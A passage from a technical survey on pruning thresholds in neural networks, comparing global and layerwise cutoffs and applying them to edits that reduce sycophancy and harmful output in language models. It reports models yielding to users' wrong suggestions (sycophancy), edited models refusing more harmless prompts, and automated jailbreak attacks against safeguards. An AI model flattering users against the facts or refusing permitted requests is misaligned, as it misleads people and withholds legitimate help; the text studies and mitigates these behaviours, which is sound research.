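But a global cutoff can remove every weight in one layer while leaving many in others. Tanaka and colleagues named this failure layer collapse. In a plain feedforward network, no signal gets past the empty layer, and further training can't repair it. With first-order scores, the largest matrix is most at risk because the matrices have equal total scores, as described earlier, so its average score is the lowest. Tanaka and colleagues' method, SynFlow, removes weights in many small rounds and recomputes the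 scores each time. If a matrix of 1,000 weights has shrunk to 50 while another still has 100, their total scores are still equal, so the average score in the shrunken matrix is twice as high and the next round removes weights mostly from other matrices.

A transformer can still work after losing a layer because the residual stream carries information past it. In *Scalpel and Brush*, deleting layer 5 of a 28-layer language model trained for mathematics lowered the share of second-order differential equations it solved correctly from 80% to 74%. Deleting both layers 5 and 17 lowered it to 26%. A threshold that empties one layer may therefore be tolerable, but one that empties several is not.

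Removing the same share of weights from every layer can also leave a small layer with too few. Biswas pruned a convolutional network that sorts internet traffic into 34 types, 33 of them attacks. Its first layer has 64 filters with three weights each, 192 in all, and its second layer has 24,576 weights. Removing the smallest 80% of the weights in every layer left the first with 38, and 46% of its filters lost all three of their weights. That is close to the 51% (0.8³) expected if the weights were removed at random.

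Even after brief retraining, the pruned networks' accuracy was 16 points lower, averaged over five independently trained networks, and macro-F1 had fallen from 0.542 to 0.271. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each class and averages the result over classes, so rare attacks count as much as common ones. With a global magnitude cutoff at the same total sparsity, or with the first layer left unpruned, macro-F1 fell by only about 0.013.

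Most of the damage from pruning an equal share of each layer was repairable. While the pruned network was retraining, the stored averages used to normalize its first layer drifted from the true ones, by up to 0.8 standard deviations in a few channels. Recomputing them, without changing any weight, reduced the loss of macro-F1 from 0.271 to 0.039. Much of the gap between the two thresholds therefore came from inaccurate averages rather than from the missing weights.

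### Rows, columns and whole matrices

Sun and colleagues tested comparison groups smaller than a layer. They removed half of the 7 billion weights in the language model LLaMA-7B, without retraining it. They removed the same share from every matrix and varied only the group within which weights were compared. The table gives perplexity on WikiText, where the unpruned model scores 5.68.

| Score | Whole matrix | Row | Column |
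|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 17.29 | 13.41 | 8.86 |
| Wanda | 7.95 | 7.26 | 8.86 |

The two scores give the same result with column groups because all the weights in a column multiply the same input. The norm of that input scales their Wanda scores equally, so Wanda ranks them by magnitude. Magnitude ignores how active the inputs are, but this doesn't matter when comparing weights that share an input. Changing only the group cut the perplexity of magnitude pruning by almost half.

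Row groups help the Wanda score for a similar reason. The score estimates how much deleting a weight changes one output of the matrix, but not how much that output matters to the rest of the network. All the weights in a row feed the same output, so the missing factor is again the same for all of them.

Sun and colleagues also tested eleven models from two other families, OPT and BLOOM, and ranking weights within rows worked better than ranking them across whole matrices in all of them. In the OPT model with 2.7 billion weights, perplexity was 14.22 with rows and 22.66 with whole matrices. The difference is larger when more weights are removed. In *DLP*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) pruned LLaMA-7B to 70% sparsity and got a perplexity of 20.46 with rows, 18.56 points lower than with whole matrices.

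When Sun and colleagues pruned two image classifiers, the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformer DeiT-B, ranking weights across the whole matrix worked slightly better than ranking them within rows. This held for both magnitude and the Wanda score. The transformer architecture can't explain the advantage of row groups in language models, since DeiT-B is also a transformer. Sun and colleagues suggest that the advantage may be specific to large language models, and they advise more care in choosing a comparison group.

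Comparing weights locally doesn't make up for a poor score, either. In the OPT model with 13 billion weights, removing the smallest 20% of the weights in each matrix raised perplexity from 10.13 to about 9,000. Removing the same share by Wanda score instead gave a perplexity of 10.07.

### Dividing the cuts among layers

Chen and colleagues compared several layerwise rules other than equal shares on LLaMA-7B, using the Wanda score without retraining. The table again gives WikiText perplexity.

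| Allocation | 10% removed | 20% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global threshold | 14.11 | 3,134 | 14,848 | 5,147 |
| Equal shares | 5.69 | 5.81 | 7.26 | 85.77 |
| LAMP | 5.69 | 5.78 | 7.57 | 185.52 |
| OWL | 5.70 | 5.80 | 7.22 | 24.46 |
| DLP | 5.70 | 5.81 | 7.17 | 20.46 |

The global threshold destroyed the model at 20% sparsity, where every other rule did almost no damage. A likely cause is that activations grow with depth, which raises Wanda scores in later layers. In the mathematics model of *Scalpel and Brush*, activations were about ten times larger in late layers than in early ones. Pruning 30% of its MLP neurons by a global ranking would have removed 98% of those in the first four layers. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers, so removing 20% of its layer weights could empty six of them.

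LAMP, which had beaten other allocations in Lee and colleagues' experiments, did worse than pruning the same fraction of every layer at sparsities of 50% and above. The bound it is based on doesn't apply directly to a network with a residual stream.

OWL, short for outlier weighed layerwise sparsity, gives each layer a share based on how many unusually high scores it contains. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the outlier rate of layer l is

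$$D_l=\frac{\text{number of scores in layer } l \text{ above } M\bar{A}_l}{\text{number of scores in layer } l},$$

where Ā_l is the layer's mean Wanda score and M is usually 5 or 7. Layers with a higher rate lose fewer weights. Like the z-score rule used against backdoors, OWL compares the shapes of the distributions and ignores their scale. The best value of M differed between LLaMA-7B, the 13-billion-weight version and Vicuna-7B, a fine-tuned relative of the same size.

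DLP, which stands for dynamic layerwise pruning, replaces the outlier rate with a median and so has no M to set. Let S_l be the median Wanda score in layer l. The layer's importance is 1 minus its share of the sum of all the medians:

$$I_l=1-\frac{S_l}{\sum_k S_k}.$$

The method then stretches these values to a chosen range and converts them into shares to remove:

$$d_l=2\alpha\,\frac{I_l-I_{\min}}{I_{\max}-I_{\min}},\qquad R_l=p+\bar{d}-d_l.$$

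Here p is the average sparsity, d̄ is the mean of the d_l, and R_l is the share of its weights that layer l loses. R_l differs by 2α between the most and least pruned layers. In LLaMA-7B at 70% sparsity, layer 1 lost 54.8% of its weights and layer 30 lost 83.2%.

DLP removes the most weights from the layers with the highest median scores. A global threshold on the same scores tends to spare those layers and remove weights from the low-scoring ones instead. Chen and colleagues argue that a high median indicates redundancy, because other weights in the layer can replace those near the middle of its distribution. A simpler explanation is that early layers matter more and happen to have lower scores, so any rule that protects them will do well. OWL uses a different formula, but the share of weights it removes from each layer follows a similar trend.

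Another of their tests supports the simpler reading. When they computed a separate share for each matrix, perplexity at 70% sparsity rose from 20.46 to 3,463. They attribute the failure to uneven cuts among the matrices. But the allocation had also reversed, with the matrices in layer 1 now losing more of their weights (79% to 84%) than those in layer 30 (56% to 74%).

Allocation matters much less for mild pruning. At 50% sparsity, equal shares, OWL and DLP were within 0.1 points of each other. The gain is also smaller in larger models. At 70% sparsity, DLP reduced perplexity from 56.26 to 13.65 in the 13-billion-weight LLaMA and from 17.54 to 9.93 in the 30-billion-weight version.

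### A single cutoff on estimated loss

Jang and colleagues tested the effect of the threshold alone in the 125-million-weight model discussed earlier. A global cutoff improved results for both scores that estimate a change in loss, but worsened them for magnitude. The differences were smaller at 70% sparsity than at 90%. On WikiText-2, the global cutoff worsened perplexity from 32.44 to 34.54 for magnitude pruning and improved it from 31.28 to 30.77 for second-order pruning.

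They also compared the global cutoff with ATP, which changes the share removed by a constant step from one layer to the next. They tuned the step at each sparsity and kept everything else the same, including the second-order score and the retraining. At 90% sparsity, perplexity on WikiText-2 was 43.84 with the global cutoff, 44.49 with equal shares in every layer, and 45.28 with ATP. On C4, a collection of web text, the global cutoff was again best at 39.15, but ATP did slightly better than equal shares, at 40.78 against 41.23. A separate allocation formula seems to add little when the score estimates the final loss.

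The full method, BEST, applies the global second-order cutoff to much larger models. Finding the cutoff takes little computation even when billions of scores are spread across several chips. Each chip counts how many of its scores fall below a trial value, and the search halves the remaining interval 50 times. On LLaMA-2-7B, BEST reached a WikiText-2 perplexity of 13.48 at 95% sparsity and 19.67 at 99%, compared with 5.47 for the unpruned model. SparseGPT, which removes an equal share of weights from each matrix, reached 18.75 and 35.53 at the same sparsities after the same amount of retraining.

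The two methods differ in more than their thresholds. BEST prunes gradually, recomputing its scores and cutoff 50 times during the first half of retraining. When Jang and colleagues instead made all the cuts in one step, using the same second-order score, and then retrained, perplexity at 90% sparsity rose from 11.60 to 14.11, compared with 13.41 for SparseGPT with retraining. So a global cutoff can do worse than a layerwise one even when its score is in the right units. This result doesn't show that layerwise cuts are generally better, because the one-step version beat SparseGPT at 70% and 99%.

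Recomputing the scores would help if deletions in different layers interact, and van der Ouderaa and colleagues' LLM Surgeon prunes in rounds for the same reason. But gradual pruning also gives the remaining weights time to adapt, and this experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Retraining can hide most of the difference between methods. Magnitude pruning of LLaMA-2-7B to 70% sparsity gave a perplexity of about 44,000 before retraining and 7.72 afterward, close to BEST's 7.52. Experiments without retraining are therefore a better guide for someone who edits some weights and does not retrain the model.

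Pruning can also have side effects that perplexity doesn't reveal. When Jang and colleagues pruned Qwen3-8B-Base to 70% sparsity with BEST, its perplexity rose only from 6.93 to 9.00, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 87.64% to 28.05%. One pruned model wrote fluent solutions but left out a step. A threshold that gives lower perplexity could still do more damage to abilities such as solving mathematics problems.

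### Removing whole neurons

Ma, Fang and Wang (2023) removed attention heads and MLP neurons in *LLM-Pruner*, along with the weights that become useless without them. Removing 20% of LLaMA-7B's parameters this way, with a first-order score and no retraining, lowered average accuracy on seven tests from 63.25% to 56.69%. They kept the gradient in their score because they computed it on text outside the model's training data, where gradients need not be close to zero.

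To score a whole head or neuron, Ma and colleagues considered adding the scores of its weights, multiplying them, taking the largest, or using only the last matrix involved. The choice affects any global ranking that mixes heads with neurons. In LLaMA-7B, a head has about 2.1 million weights and an MLP neuron about 12,300. If the average score per weight is the same in both, the head's total is about 170 times the neuron's, so a global threshold on summed scores would remove neurons long before any head. Taking the largest score makes the gap much smaller.

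*Scalpel and Brush* compares thresholds only on MLP neurons. An AI agent had to remove as many neurons as possible from the mathematics model without lowering BLEU by more than 0.01 on any of three types of differential equation. BLEU measures how closely an answer's text matches a reference. Conventional pruning that removed the same share of neurons from each layer failed this test at 5%, 10% and 20%, whether it chose neurons by Wanda score, by first-order score or at random.

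One of the agent's three runs passed with equal shares at 15%, 18% and 19%, so equal shares were not the whole reason. That run measured activations over the model's entire answer, while the conventional methods used only the last 700 tokens. At 20%, its selection overlapped heavily with the conventional Wanda selection, yet the model solved 70% of the second-order equations, compared with 44% under the conventional selection. The choice of scoring examples can evidently matter as much as the comparison group.

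Another run compared the two thresholds directly at 12.5%. The global ranking passed, but the within-layer ranking failed because BLEU on second-order equations dropped by 0.016. This is weak evidence, as the test had only 50 problems of each type and the two versions solved 43 and 42 of the second-order equations.

The runs also spared different layers. In one, removing a neuron from the first seven layers did 14 times as much damage as removing one from the late layers, so the agent left the first seven alone and removed 41% of the neurons in the last seven. The run with the global ranking removed 58% of the neurons in the first six layers. Both selections passed on two further sets of problems that the agent had never seen. They shared only 86 neurons, compared with about 4,700 expected for two random selections of the same sizes. An edit could therefore succeed even when it was concentrated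 in layers where removing each neuron did more damage.

The difference is larger on a second task in *Scalpel and Brush*, sorting short comments into seven emotions. A search without the agent tried three ways of dividing the pruning across layers, all using the same Wanda-type score for neurons. With a global ranking, it could remove 15.9% of neurons before macro-F1 fell by more than 0.01 on the development set, and the result held on two other sets. It could remove only 2.5–4% when it took an equal share from each layer or a share that grew steadily with depth.

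But the model was poor at this task before pruning, with a macro-F1 of about 0.19, and random variation in the measured change was about twice the permitted loss. During the search, removing 10% failed the test and removing 15% passed. The test also missed a side effect because it had the model choose among the seven labels by probability. When the pruned model answered freely, it named one of the seven labels only 18% of the time, down from 39% before pruning.

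### Results that comparability does not explain

Which threshold works better depends on more than whether scores are comparable across layers. Comparability alone would favor a global threshold with loss-based scores and a layerwise threshold with magnitude or Wanda scores, but the global threshold worked better on the intrusion detector with plain magnitudes. Equal shares failed there because 38 weights were too few to connect 64 filters to the input, a problem unrelated to the scores' units. Biswas also varied the number of filters and found that the fraction still connected predicted the damage better than the number of surviving weights did. Leaving too few weights in the input layer of a different type of network caused the same collapse.

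The emotion task is another, less certain exception. Its score was a neuron's typical activation times the norm of its outgoing weights, which is the size of the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream. Like the corrected neuron score discussed earlier, this score is unaffected by rescaling, so it has the same units in every layer. But it doesn't estimate the effect on the output. The residual stream tends to grow with depth, and each layer normalizes it before using it, so an addition of a given size makes less difference in a late layer. The global ranking still did better than the layerwise one, even though it probably overrated late neurons.

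These exceptions suggest that a threshold also has to leave every part of the network with enough weights to function. A global threshold can remove too much from layers with low scores, while taking an equal share from every layer can leave too little in those that have few weights to begin with. In the emotion task, the global ranking removed about one in six MLP neurons and nothing from attention, so every layer may have kept enough to function. On LLaMA-7B, the global threshold applied to both attention and MLP weights, and the damage was already visible at 10% sparsity.

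A global threshold can be combined with a limit on how much is removed from any layer. Biswas cites earlier work that prevents layer collapse under global magnitude pruning by keeping a minimum number of weights in each layer. The agent in *Scalpel and Brush* tried something similar in one run on the emotion task. It ranked neurons by their influence on the choice of label but removed no more than 65% from any layer. Without the limit, pruning by this ranking had nearly emptied the late layers, and the model stopped recognizing the rarer emotions. With the limit, the agent removed 55% of all MLP neurons, and the pruned model passed on the development set and on one hidden set. On the other hidden set, macro-F1 fell by 0.047, more than the permitted 0.01.

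## How removing a behavior differs from compressing a model

Behavior removal edits weights at the opposite end of the ranking from pruning, and far fewer of them. *Scalpel and Brush* applied both methods to the same mathematics model. On differential equations, pruning shrank the model by 9.4% to 11.2%, while the edits meant to raise its score altered at most 0.0084% of its weights. Shapira and colleagues deleted 1,000 weights to reduce sycophancy, a share almost 600 times smaller than that 0.0084%. So few deletions can't empty a layer, but a threshold can put nearly all of them in one matrix.

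### Picking from the top of the ranking

In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models that Shapira and colleagues edited, the smallest matrix eligible for deletion has 4.2 million weights. A thousand deletions can't empty it, wherever the threshold falls. They also can't cut a small layer off from its input, as removing equal shares did in Biswas's network. Comparing weights within rows, which helped the Wanda score in language models, isn't possible with so few deletions. Two of the MLP matrices in each layer have 14,336 rows, so removing an equal share from every row would take at least 14,336 deletions per matrix.

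The main concern becomes how concentrated the edit is. As in the earlier calculation with normally distributed weights, a modest difference in spread can put nearly all of the highest scores in one matrix. If two matrices are the same size but the second has a 20% wider spread, selecting the top one in ten million weights across both takes more than 300 from the second for every one from the first.

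Real scores may have heavier tails than a normal distribution, which would make the edit less concentrated in one matrix. If the number of scores above t falls in proportion to 1/t³, the second matrix has about 1.7 (1.2³) selected weights for every one in the first, however high the cutoff. An editor who uses a global threshold has to count the selected weights in each matrix, because the averages and spreads of the scores aren't enough to predict how those weights will be split.

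Removing high-scoring weights is also risky. Orgad and colleagues cite work by Yu and colleagues (2025), who found single weights whose removal can cripple a language model. Compression should keep such weights, but an edit that targets the highest-scoring weights may remove them unless the editor also checks what else each weight does.

Importance scores stay more accurate after a small edit than after heavy pruning. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) recomputed the scores after pruning and compared the new ranking of the surviving parts with the old one. The rank correlation was 0.95 to 0.98 at 10% sparsity and 0.69 to 0.77 at 50%, and the parts near the top and bottom moved least. Deleting 1,000 weights should disturb the ranking even less, so there is less reason to recompute the scores between rounds than in heavy pruning, where BEST does so.

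Shapira and colleagues scored every weight once and deleted all 1,000 together. They warn that even a small number of deletions may interact strongly. Two high-scoring weights may do the same job, like u and v in the earlier example, in which case deleting the second adds little.

### Two scores and two thresholds

Compression needs only one score because its only goal is to keep the model working. Behavior removal must also disable something the model does. *PruneForget* (2026) describes a method that prunes image models while making them forget chosen training data. Scoring weights only on the data the model should retain made the forgetting worse.

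Each score needs its own threshold. Orgad and colleagues, whose method Shapira and colleagues adopted, select weights by set difference:

$$S(p,q)=T_q\setminus P_p .$$

T_q is the set of weights in the top fraction q by target score, and P_p is the set in the top fraction p by preservation score. The edit deletes every weight in T_q that is not also in P_p. The target score keeps its sign because a weight with a large negative score suppresses the behavior, so deleting it would make the behavior stronger. Raising q strengthens the edit. Raising p protects more of the model's other abilities, but it may also protect weights that the behavior depends on.

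The size of this edit depends on how much the two sets overlap. Shapira and colleagues instead fixed the size at 1,000 weights, so lower-ranked weights replace any that the protection rule excludes and may be less effective. When Orgad and colleagues spared the top group and deleted the next-ranked one, the behavior decreased less.

The two thresholds can also use different comparison groups. In the two-layer example, treat each layer as one matrix and give every weight a preservation score:

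| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Target scores | 9, 8, 7, 1 | 3, 2, 1, 0.5 |
| Preservation scores | 6, 5, 4, 1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 |

An editor who protects two weights and deletes two could combine the rules in several ways. The table identifies each weight by its target score.

| Protection rule | Deletion rule | Protected | Deleted | Total target score | Total preservation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
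| Top one in each matrix | Highest target scores overall | 9, 3 | 8, 7 | 15 | 9 |
| Top two overall | Highest target scores overall | 9, 8 | 7, 3 | 10 | 4.3 |
| Top one in each matrix | Highest percentile ranks | 9, 3 | 8, 2 | 10 | 5.1 |

Protecting one weight per matrix uses half the protection on layer B, where no deletion would do much harm. This leaves the 8 in layer A unprotected, and a global deletion rule then deletes both weights from that layer, where side effects are largest. Protecting the top two weights overall cuts the predicted side effects by more than half but lowers the target score by a third. Percentile ranks also spread the deletions over both layers, and give the same target score with slightly more harm.

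This comparison assumes that preservation scores are comparable between layers. If they aren't, a global rule may protect only weights in the wrong layer, and protecting some weights in every matrix is safer.

### The sycophancy study

Shapira and colleagues used the combination in the last row of the table, with protection in each matrix and deletion by percentile rank, to test an explanation of factual sycophancy. On their account, a model gives in to a user through the same process it uses to revise an answer in light of any new information. The two tendencies go together across models. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and a reliable source's 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time.

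Researchers edited Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to test whether the two tendencies also depend on the same weights. Half of the target set consisted of wrong suggestions and half of unexplained doubts. The user voiced the suggestion or doubt before the model answered in half of the examples, and afterward in the other half.

The rule protected the 0.005% of weights in each matrix with the highest preservation scores. In Llama, that is about 349,000 weights, or roughly 350 for every weight deleted.

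The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model gave in to the user. The random edit is the matched control described earlier.

| Test | Llama, original | Llama, edited | Llama, random edit | Qwen, original | Qwen, edited | Qwen, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, same wording as the target set | 57.4 | 37.5 | 57.4 | 51.3 | 29.4 | 50.8 |
| New dataset, more natural wording | 56.5 | 38.6 | 56.4 | 54.7 | 33.6 | 54.7 |
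| User objects after the model has answered | 84.7 | 48.6 | 84.7 | 38.1 | 14.8 | 37.9 |
| User gives an argument for the wrong answer | 89.7 | 55.4 | 89.3 | 72.1 | 45.5 | 72.6 |

The edit reduced sycophancy in every test, but much of it remained. In Llama, a system prompt telling the model to check claims before agreeing did better on the first test, lowering the sycophancy rate to 21.8%. But the prompt barely helped when the user gave an argument, where the rate was 79.2%, and it cut accuracy on trivia questions from 62.4% to 37.2%. After the weight edit, Llama still answered 61.6% of those questions correctly, and neither model lost more than four points on any of twelve general benchmarks. The edit did not consistently reduce other kinds of sycophancy, such as overly positive feedback on a user's work.

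To measure the loss of useful corrections, Shapira and colleagues recorded how much a claim changed the log-odds of the answer it supported, where the odds are the answer's probability divided by the combined probability of all other answers. When Llama's first answer was wrong, a correct claim from a reliable source typically multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 460 before the edit, but by only about 17 afterward. A wrong claim from the user multiplied the odds of the wrong answer by about 270 before the edit and about 38 afterward.

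On the log scale, the edit weakened the effect of useful corrections from reliable sources by 53% in Llama, but weakened the effect of harmful suggestions from users by only 35%. The result was better in Qwen, where the effect of corrections fell by 25% and the effect of harmful suggestions by 42%. The edited models could still learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt, so they hadn't lost the general ability to use new information.

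Part of the reason may be that the two behaviors share weights. Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection with a target set in which only reliable sources made claims. Of the 1,000 weights selected, 39% in Llama and 30% in Qwen were also in the sycophancy edit. Repeating the sycophancy selection with fresh examples gave an overlap of 85% in Llama and 70% in Qwen, while a target set of plain factual questions gave 1% or less. Adding examples of useful corrections to the preservation set would probably protect some of the shared weights, but the edit could then no longer change them. Shapira and colleagues leave separating the two behaviors as an open goal.

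### Where the 1,000 deletions fall

Shapira and colleagues in effect use a layerwise threshold with equal shares, although in their main description they select the highest-scoring weights across the model, which sounds like a global threshold. Their full formula first replaces each target score with its percentile rank among the unprotected weights of the same matrix, and then pools the candidates. As shown earlier, one cutoff on such ranks removes the same share of every matrix.

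The dimensions of the model determine what those shares are. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8-billion-weight version has 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers and an MLP width of 14,336. It has 32 attention heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, so its key and value matrices are a quarter the size of its query and output matrices. Each layer has seven matrices open to deletion, with the same shapes in every layer. Deleting 1,000 of the 7 billion eligible weights in equal shares gives these averages:

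| Matrices in each layer | Weights in each matrix | Deletions in each matrix | Deletions per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and output | 16.8 million | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Key and value | 4.2 million | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Three MLP matrices | 58.7 million | 8.4 | 25.2 |
| All seven | | | 31.25 |

The program deletes about 31 weights in each layer, including roughly 8 in each MLP matrix. The exact number depends on how the program defines a percentile rank and breaks ties, but the common definitions all give between 27 and 34 per layer. About 81% of the deletions fall in MLP matrices because those matrices hold 81% of the eligible weights.

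This allocation follows from the published formula and is not an experimental finding. A target set about arithmetic would also lead to about 31 deletions in each layer, and so would replacing the scores with random numbers. The depth of the deleted weights therefore can't show where in the model sycophancy is located. The study's comparisons can't show this either, because the random edit copies the same allocation and the overlap between target sets measures only whether the selections agree on the weights within each matrix.

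Shapira and colleagues use ranks because raw scores can differ in scale between matrices. That reason would be stronger for magnitudes or Wanda scores than for first-order scores, because a matrix with higher first-order scores may do more to produce the behavior. But equal shares prevent the edit from concentrating in one matrix. Pooling the raw scores, with the same protected weights and the same 1,000 deletions, would show whether preserving score differences between matrices matters more than spreading the edit across them.

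### Finding the depth of sycophancy

Locating sycophancy requires a measurement that can differ between layers. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) made such a measurement in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, using the same Llama model, whose layers they number from 0 to 31. They chose questions that the model answered correctly until the user stated a wrong opinion. Then they copied the last token's residual stream from a run without the opinion into a run with it, one layer at a time, and measured how much this restored the correct answer.

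Recovery began around layer 12. The control prompts swapped the letters attached to two answer choices and stated no opinion, so the model had to find the right answer under a new letter. With these prompts, copying had almost no effect before layer 17, which suggests that the user's opinion reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves its answer. A small set of attention heads before layer 17 carried the opinion, and disabling them removed most of the sycophancy with little loss of accuracy.

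In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) instead estimated which answer the model favored at each layer. Llama's preference shifted toward the user's wrong answer around layers 16 to 19. Their method detects an opinion only once it affects the ranking of the answers, which may be why it points to later layers.

Given these findings, deleting the same number of weights from every layer looks like an imprecise way to target sycophancy. About 375 of the 1,000 deletions fall in layers 0 to 11, before the point where copying the last token's stream begins to restore the answer. Only about 96 fall in value and output matrices, which attention heads use to carry information between tokens. The early deletions may still matter, because the model has to process the user's words before it can pass the opinion on. MLP weights may matter too, and the study of attention heads did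 not test them individually. But some of the deletions may contribute nothing, and the reduction in sycophancy could come from a small part of the edit.

The behavior may also have no single location. Chen, Ying and colleagues found that when a user expressed doubt without naming another answer, only 4 of the 10 most important heads were the same as when the user stated an opinion. Half of Shapira and colleagues' target set was such doubts, so their 1,000 deletions had to cover both mechanisms. In Llama, the edit reduced the effect of a user's wrong suggestion by 35% on the log-odds scale, but the effect of doubt about a correct answer by only 11%.

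Deleting the selected weights in only one range of layers at a time would show which of them the unwanted behavior depends on. Orgad and colleagues ran this test on the weights responsible for harmful answers.

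## Deleting the weights behind harmful output

Two 2026 studies deleted weights to stop language models from giving harmful answers. Both come closer than the sycophancy study to testing how to allocate deletions across the model. One compares cutting every matrix equally with using a search to choose which matrices to cut. The other deletes its selected weights in one range of layers at a time.

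### Choosing matrices before weights

In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted a method that needs no gradients and so runs on modest hardware. The title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains small subnetworks that can do a task on their own. They argue that some of these subnetworks produce unsafe answers and survive safety training.

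The method starts with answers from the model to be edited, which a separate classifier sorts into safe and unsafe. It keeps 32 varied examples from each group, each cut off at 50 tokens. It then computes Wanda scores on the answer tokens alone, because the harm lies in what the model writes. A weight's final score is its Wanda score on the unsafe answers divided by its Wanda score on the safe ones.

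This ratio behaves differently from an ordinary Wanda score. Let a_j be the activity of input j, measured on unsafe answers (u) or safe answers (s), and let ε be a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Then

$$I_{ij}=\frac{|W_{ij}|\,a_j^{u}}{|W_{ij}|\,a_j^{s}+\varepsilon}\approx\frac{a_j^{u}}{a_j^{s}} .$$

The size of the weight cancels. All the weights in a column multiply the same input, so they share a score, and the method in effect deletes whole columns. In the second MLP matrix of a layer, that amounts to removing neurons. (The formula printed in the paper takes one norm per token, which would give every weight in a matrix the same ratio. The derivation here takes one norm per input, as the original Wanda score does.)

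Si and colleagues think raw ratios aren't comparable between matrices, so they convert them to z-scores within each matrix. They add up the top 10% of z-scores in each matrix and use the totals to decide which matrix to cut. Like Zheng and colleagues' backdoor rule, this method favors matrices in which some inputs stand out, so a matrix whose inputs were all exactly twice as active during unsafe answers would get no priority. The conversion also does little to correct for differences in units, since any factor that inflates both Wanda scores already cancels in the ratio.

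The greedy version of the method deletes the highest-scoring 10% of weights from the matrix with the highest total score, recomputes the scores, and repeats until at least 3% of the model's weights are gone. Beam search tracks five partly edited models instead of one. At each step, it tries up to five further cuts on each model and keeps the five results that best raise the loss on unsafe answers while keeping it low on safe ones. Both versions choose each matrix to cut from the whole network, but they always delete a fixed share of that matrix's weights.

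### An even cut against a search

On Mistral-7B, Si and colleagues also tried removing 3% of the weights evenly in a single pass. The table compares the results. Utility is a language model's 1-to-10 rating of answers to ordinary requests, and the refusal column covers harmless prompts that look dangerous.

| Edit | Unsafe answers (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 | 22.7 | 8.07 |
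| Even 3% cut | 11.2 | 36.3 | 2.70 |
| Greedy search | 1.67 | 46.0 | 6.96 |
| Beam search | 1.17 | 46.0 | 7.13 |

The even cut badly damaged the model, and some of the drop in unsafe answers may only reflect the model's poor writing. Greedy and beam search both did far better on safety and utility, though they doubled the refusals of harmless prompts. The difference between the two searches is small compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% interval for the beam search result runs from 0.33% to 2.33%.

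The damage may come from where the cuts fall. Si and colleagues count 27 cuts in the searched model, 18 on attention output matrices and 9 on second MLP matrices. Both types write to the residual stream, and none of the cuts fell on matrices that read from it. In two larger Mistral models, the search again cut only these two types, with about two-thirds of the cuts on attention output. An even cut also affects the reading matrices. A layer's query, key and value matrices share their inputs, so they would all lose the same columns. In Mistral-7B, a 3% cut would stop each layer's attention from reading about 120 of the stream's 4,096 coordinates.

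This is the closest to a direct comparison of allocations for harmful output, but it doesn't isolate the effect of allocation. The even cut happened in one pass, while the searches recomputed the scores after every cut. That difference may matter, because BEST, the pruning method discussed earlier, lost much of its advantage when it made all its cuts at once. Si and colleagues also gave the searches an advantage by picking the best checkpoint along the way, using separate tests of safety and utility.

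The budgets may not match either. Mistral-7B's layers have the same shape as Llama-3.1-8B's, so a tenth of an attention output matrix is about 1.7 million weights, and a tenth of an MLP's second matrix is about 5.9 million. If the search made each of the 27 cuts once, it removed 83 million weights, or 1.2% of those in the layers, which is well under half of what the even cut removed. Either the search cut some matrices repeatedly or the chosen checkpoint came before the 3% limit. A cleaner test would remove the same total number of weights with both methods, and either apply the search's final division of cuts in one pass or make the even cut in rounds with fresh scores.

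Another of their experiments varies concentration indirectly. Si and colleagues changed the share removed in each cut and measured only the rate of unsafe answers:

| Share of the matrix removed per cut | Unsafe answers (%) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7.50 |
| 10% | 1.67 |
| 15% | 3.83 |
| 20% | 5.00 |

When the total deleted is the same, larger cuts concentrate the edit in fewer matrices and leave fewer chances to recompute scores. Both could explain the worse results at 15% and 20%. The 1% cuts gave the worst result of all, even though they allow the most frequent rescoring. Si and colleagues attribute this to the cuts being too small to change the model's behavior. If so, the total deleted, or the edit's effective strength, also differed.

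The search was compared with an even cut only in Mistral-7B, but it reduced unsafe answers in other models too. With beam search, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 24.2% to 4.33% in the 12-billion-weight Mistral-Nemo and from 15.8% to 3.83% in the 23-billion-weight Mistral-Small. In each of these two models, refusals of harmless prompts rose by about eight points, much less than in Mistral-7B, and utility fell by about one point. In Gemma-7B, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 42.5% to 65.0%.

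Much of the improvement in Mistral-7B came from additional refusals. On the harmful test prompts, its refusal rate rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. The edited model gave a lower probability to the first word of an unsafe answer and a higher one to typical refusal phrases. The lower rate of unsafe answers therefore doesn't establish that the model has lost the ability to write them. The edit also reduced the success rates of four automated attacks, which search for prompts that get around safeguards, from 46–54% to 0.67–21.8%.

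### A much smaller edit with signed scores

Orgad and colleagues tried to remove that ability itself. Their method, B-TAP, uses the signed first-order scores and the two-threshold selection described earlier. They edited Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion weights. For each model, the target set had 412 harmful requests, paired with the answers the model gave when its refusals were disabled. The preservation set had 412 ordinary instructions, with safety-related ones filtered out.

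They tried many pairs of thresholds and chose the one that kept the most accuracy on trivia questions while bringing harm below a set level. In Llama, that pair made the top 0.004% of weights by target score candidates for deletion and protected the top 0.07% by preservation score. The target shares were smaller in Qwen, at 0.001% and 0.0007%. The paper estimates that, after protection, the edits removed roughly 0.0005% of a model's weights. That would be about 40,000 weights in Llama, or 40 times as many as Shapira and colleagues deleted. The share is still only 1/6,000 of that removed in the even cut of Mistral-7B.

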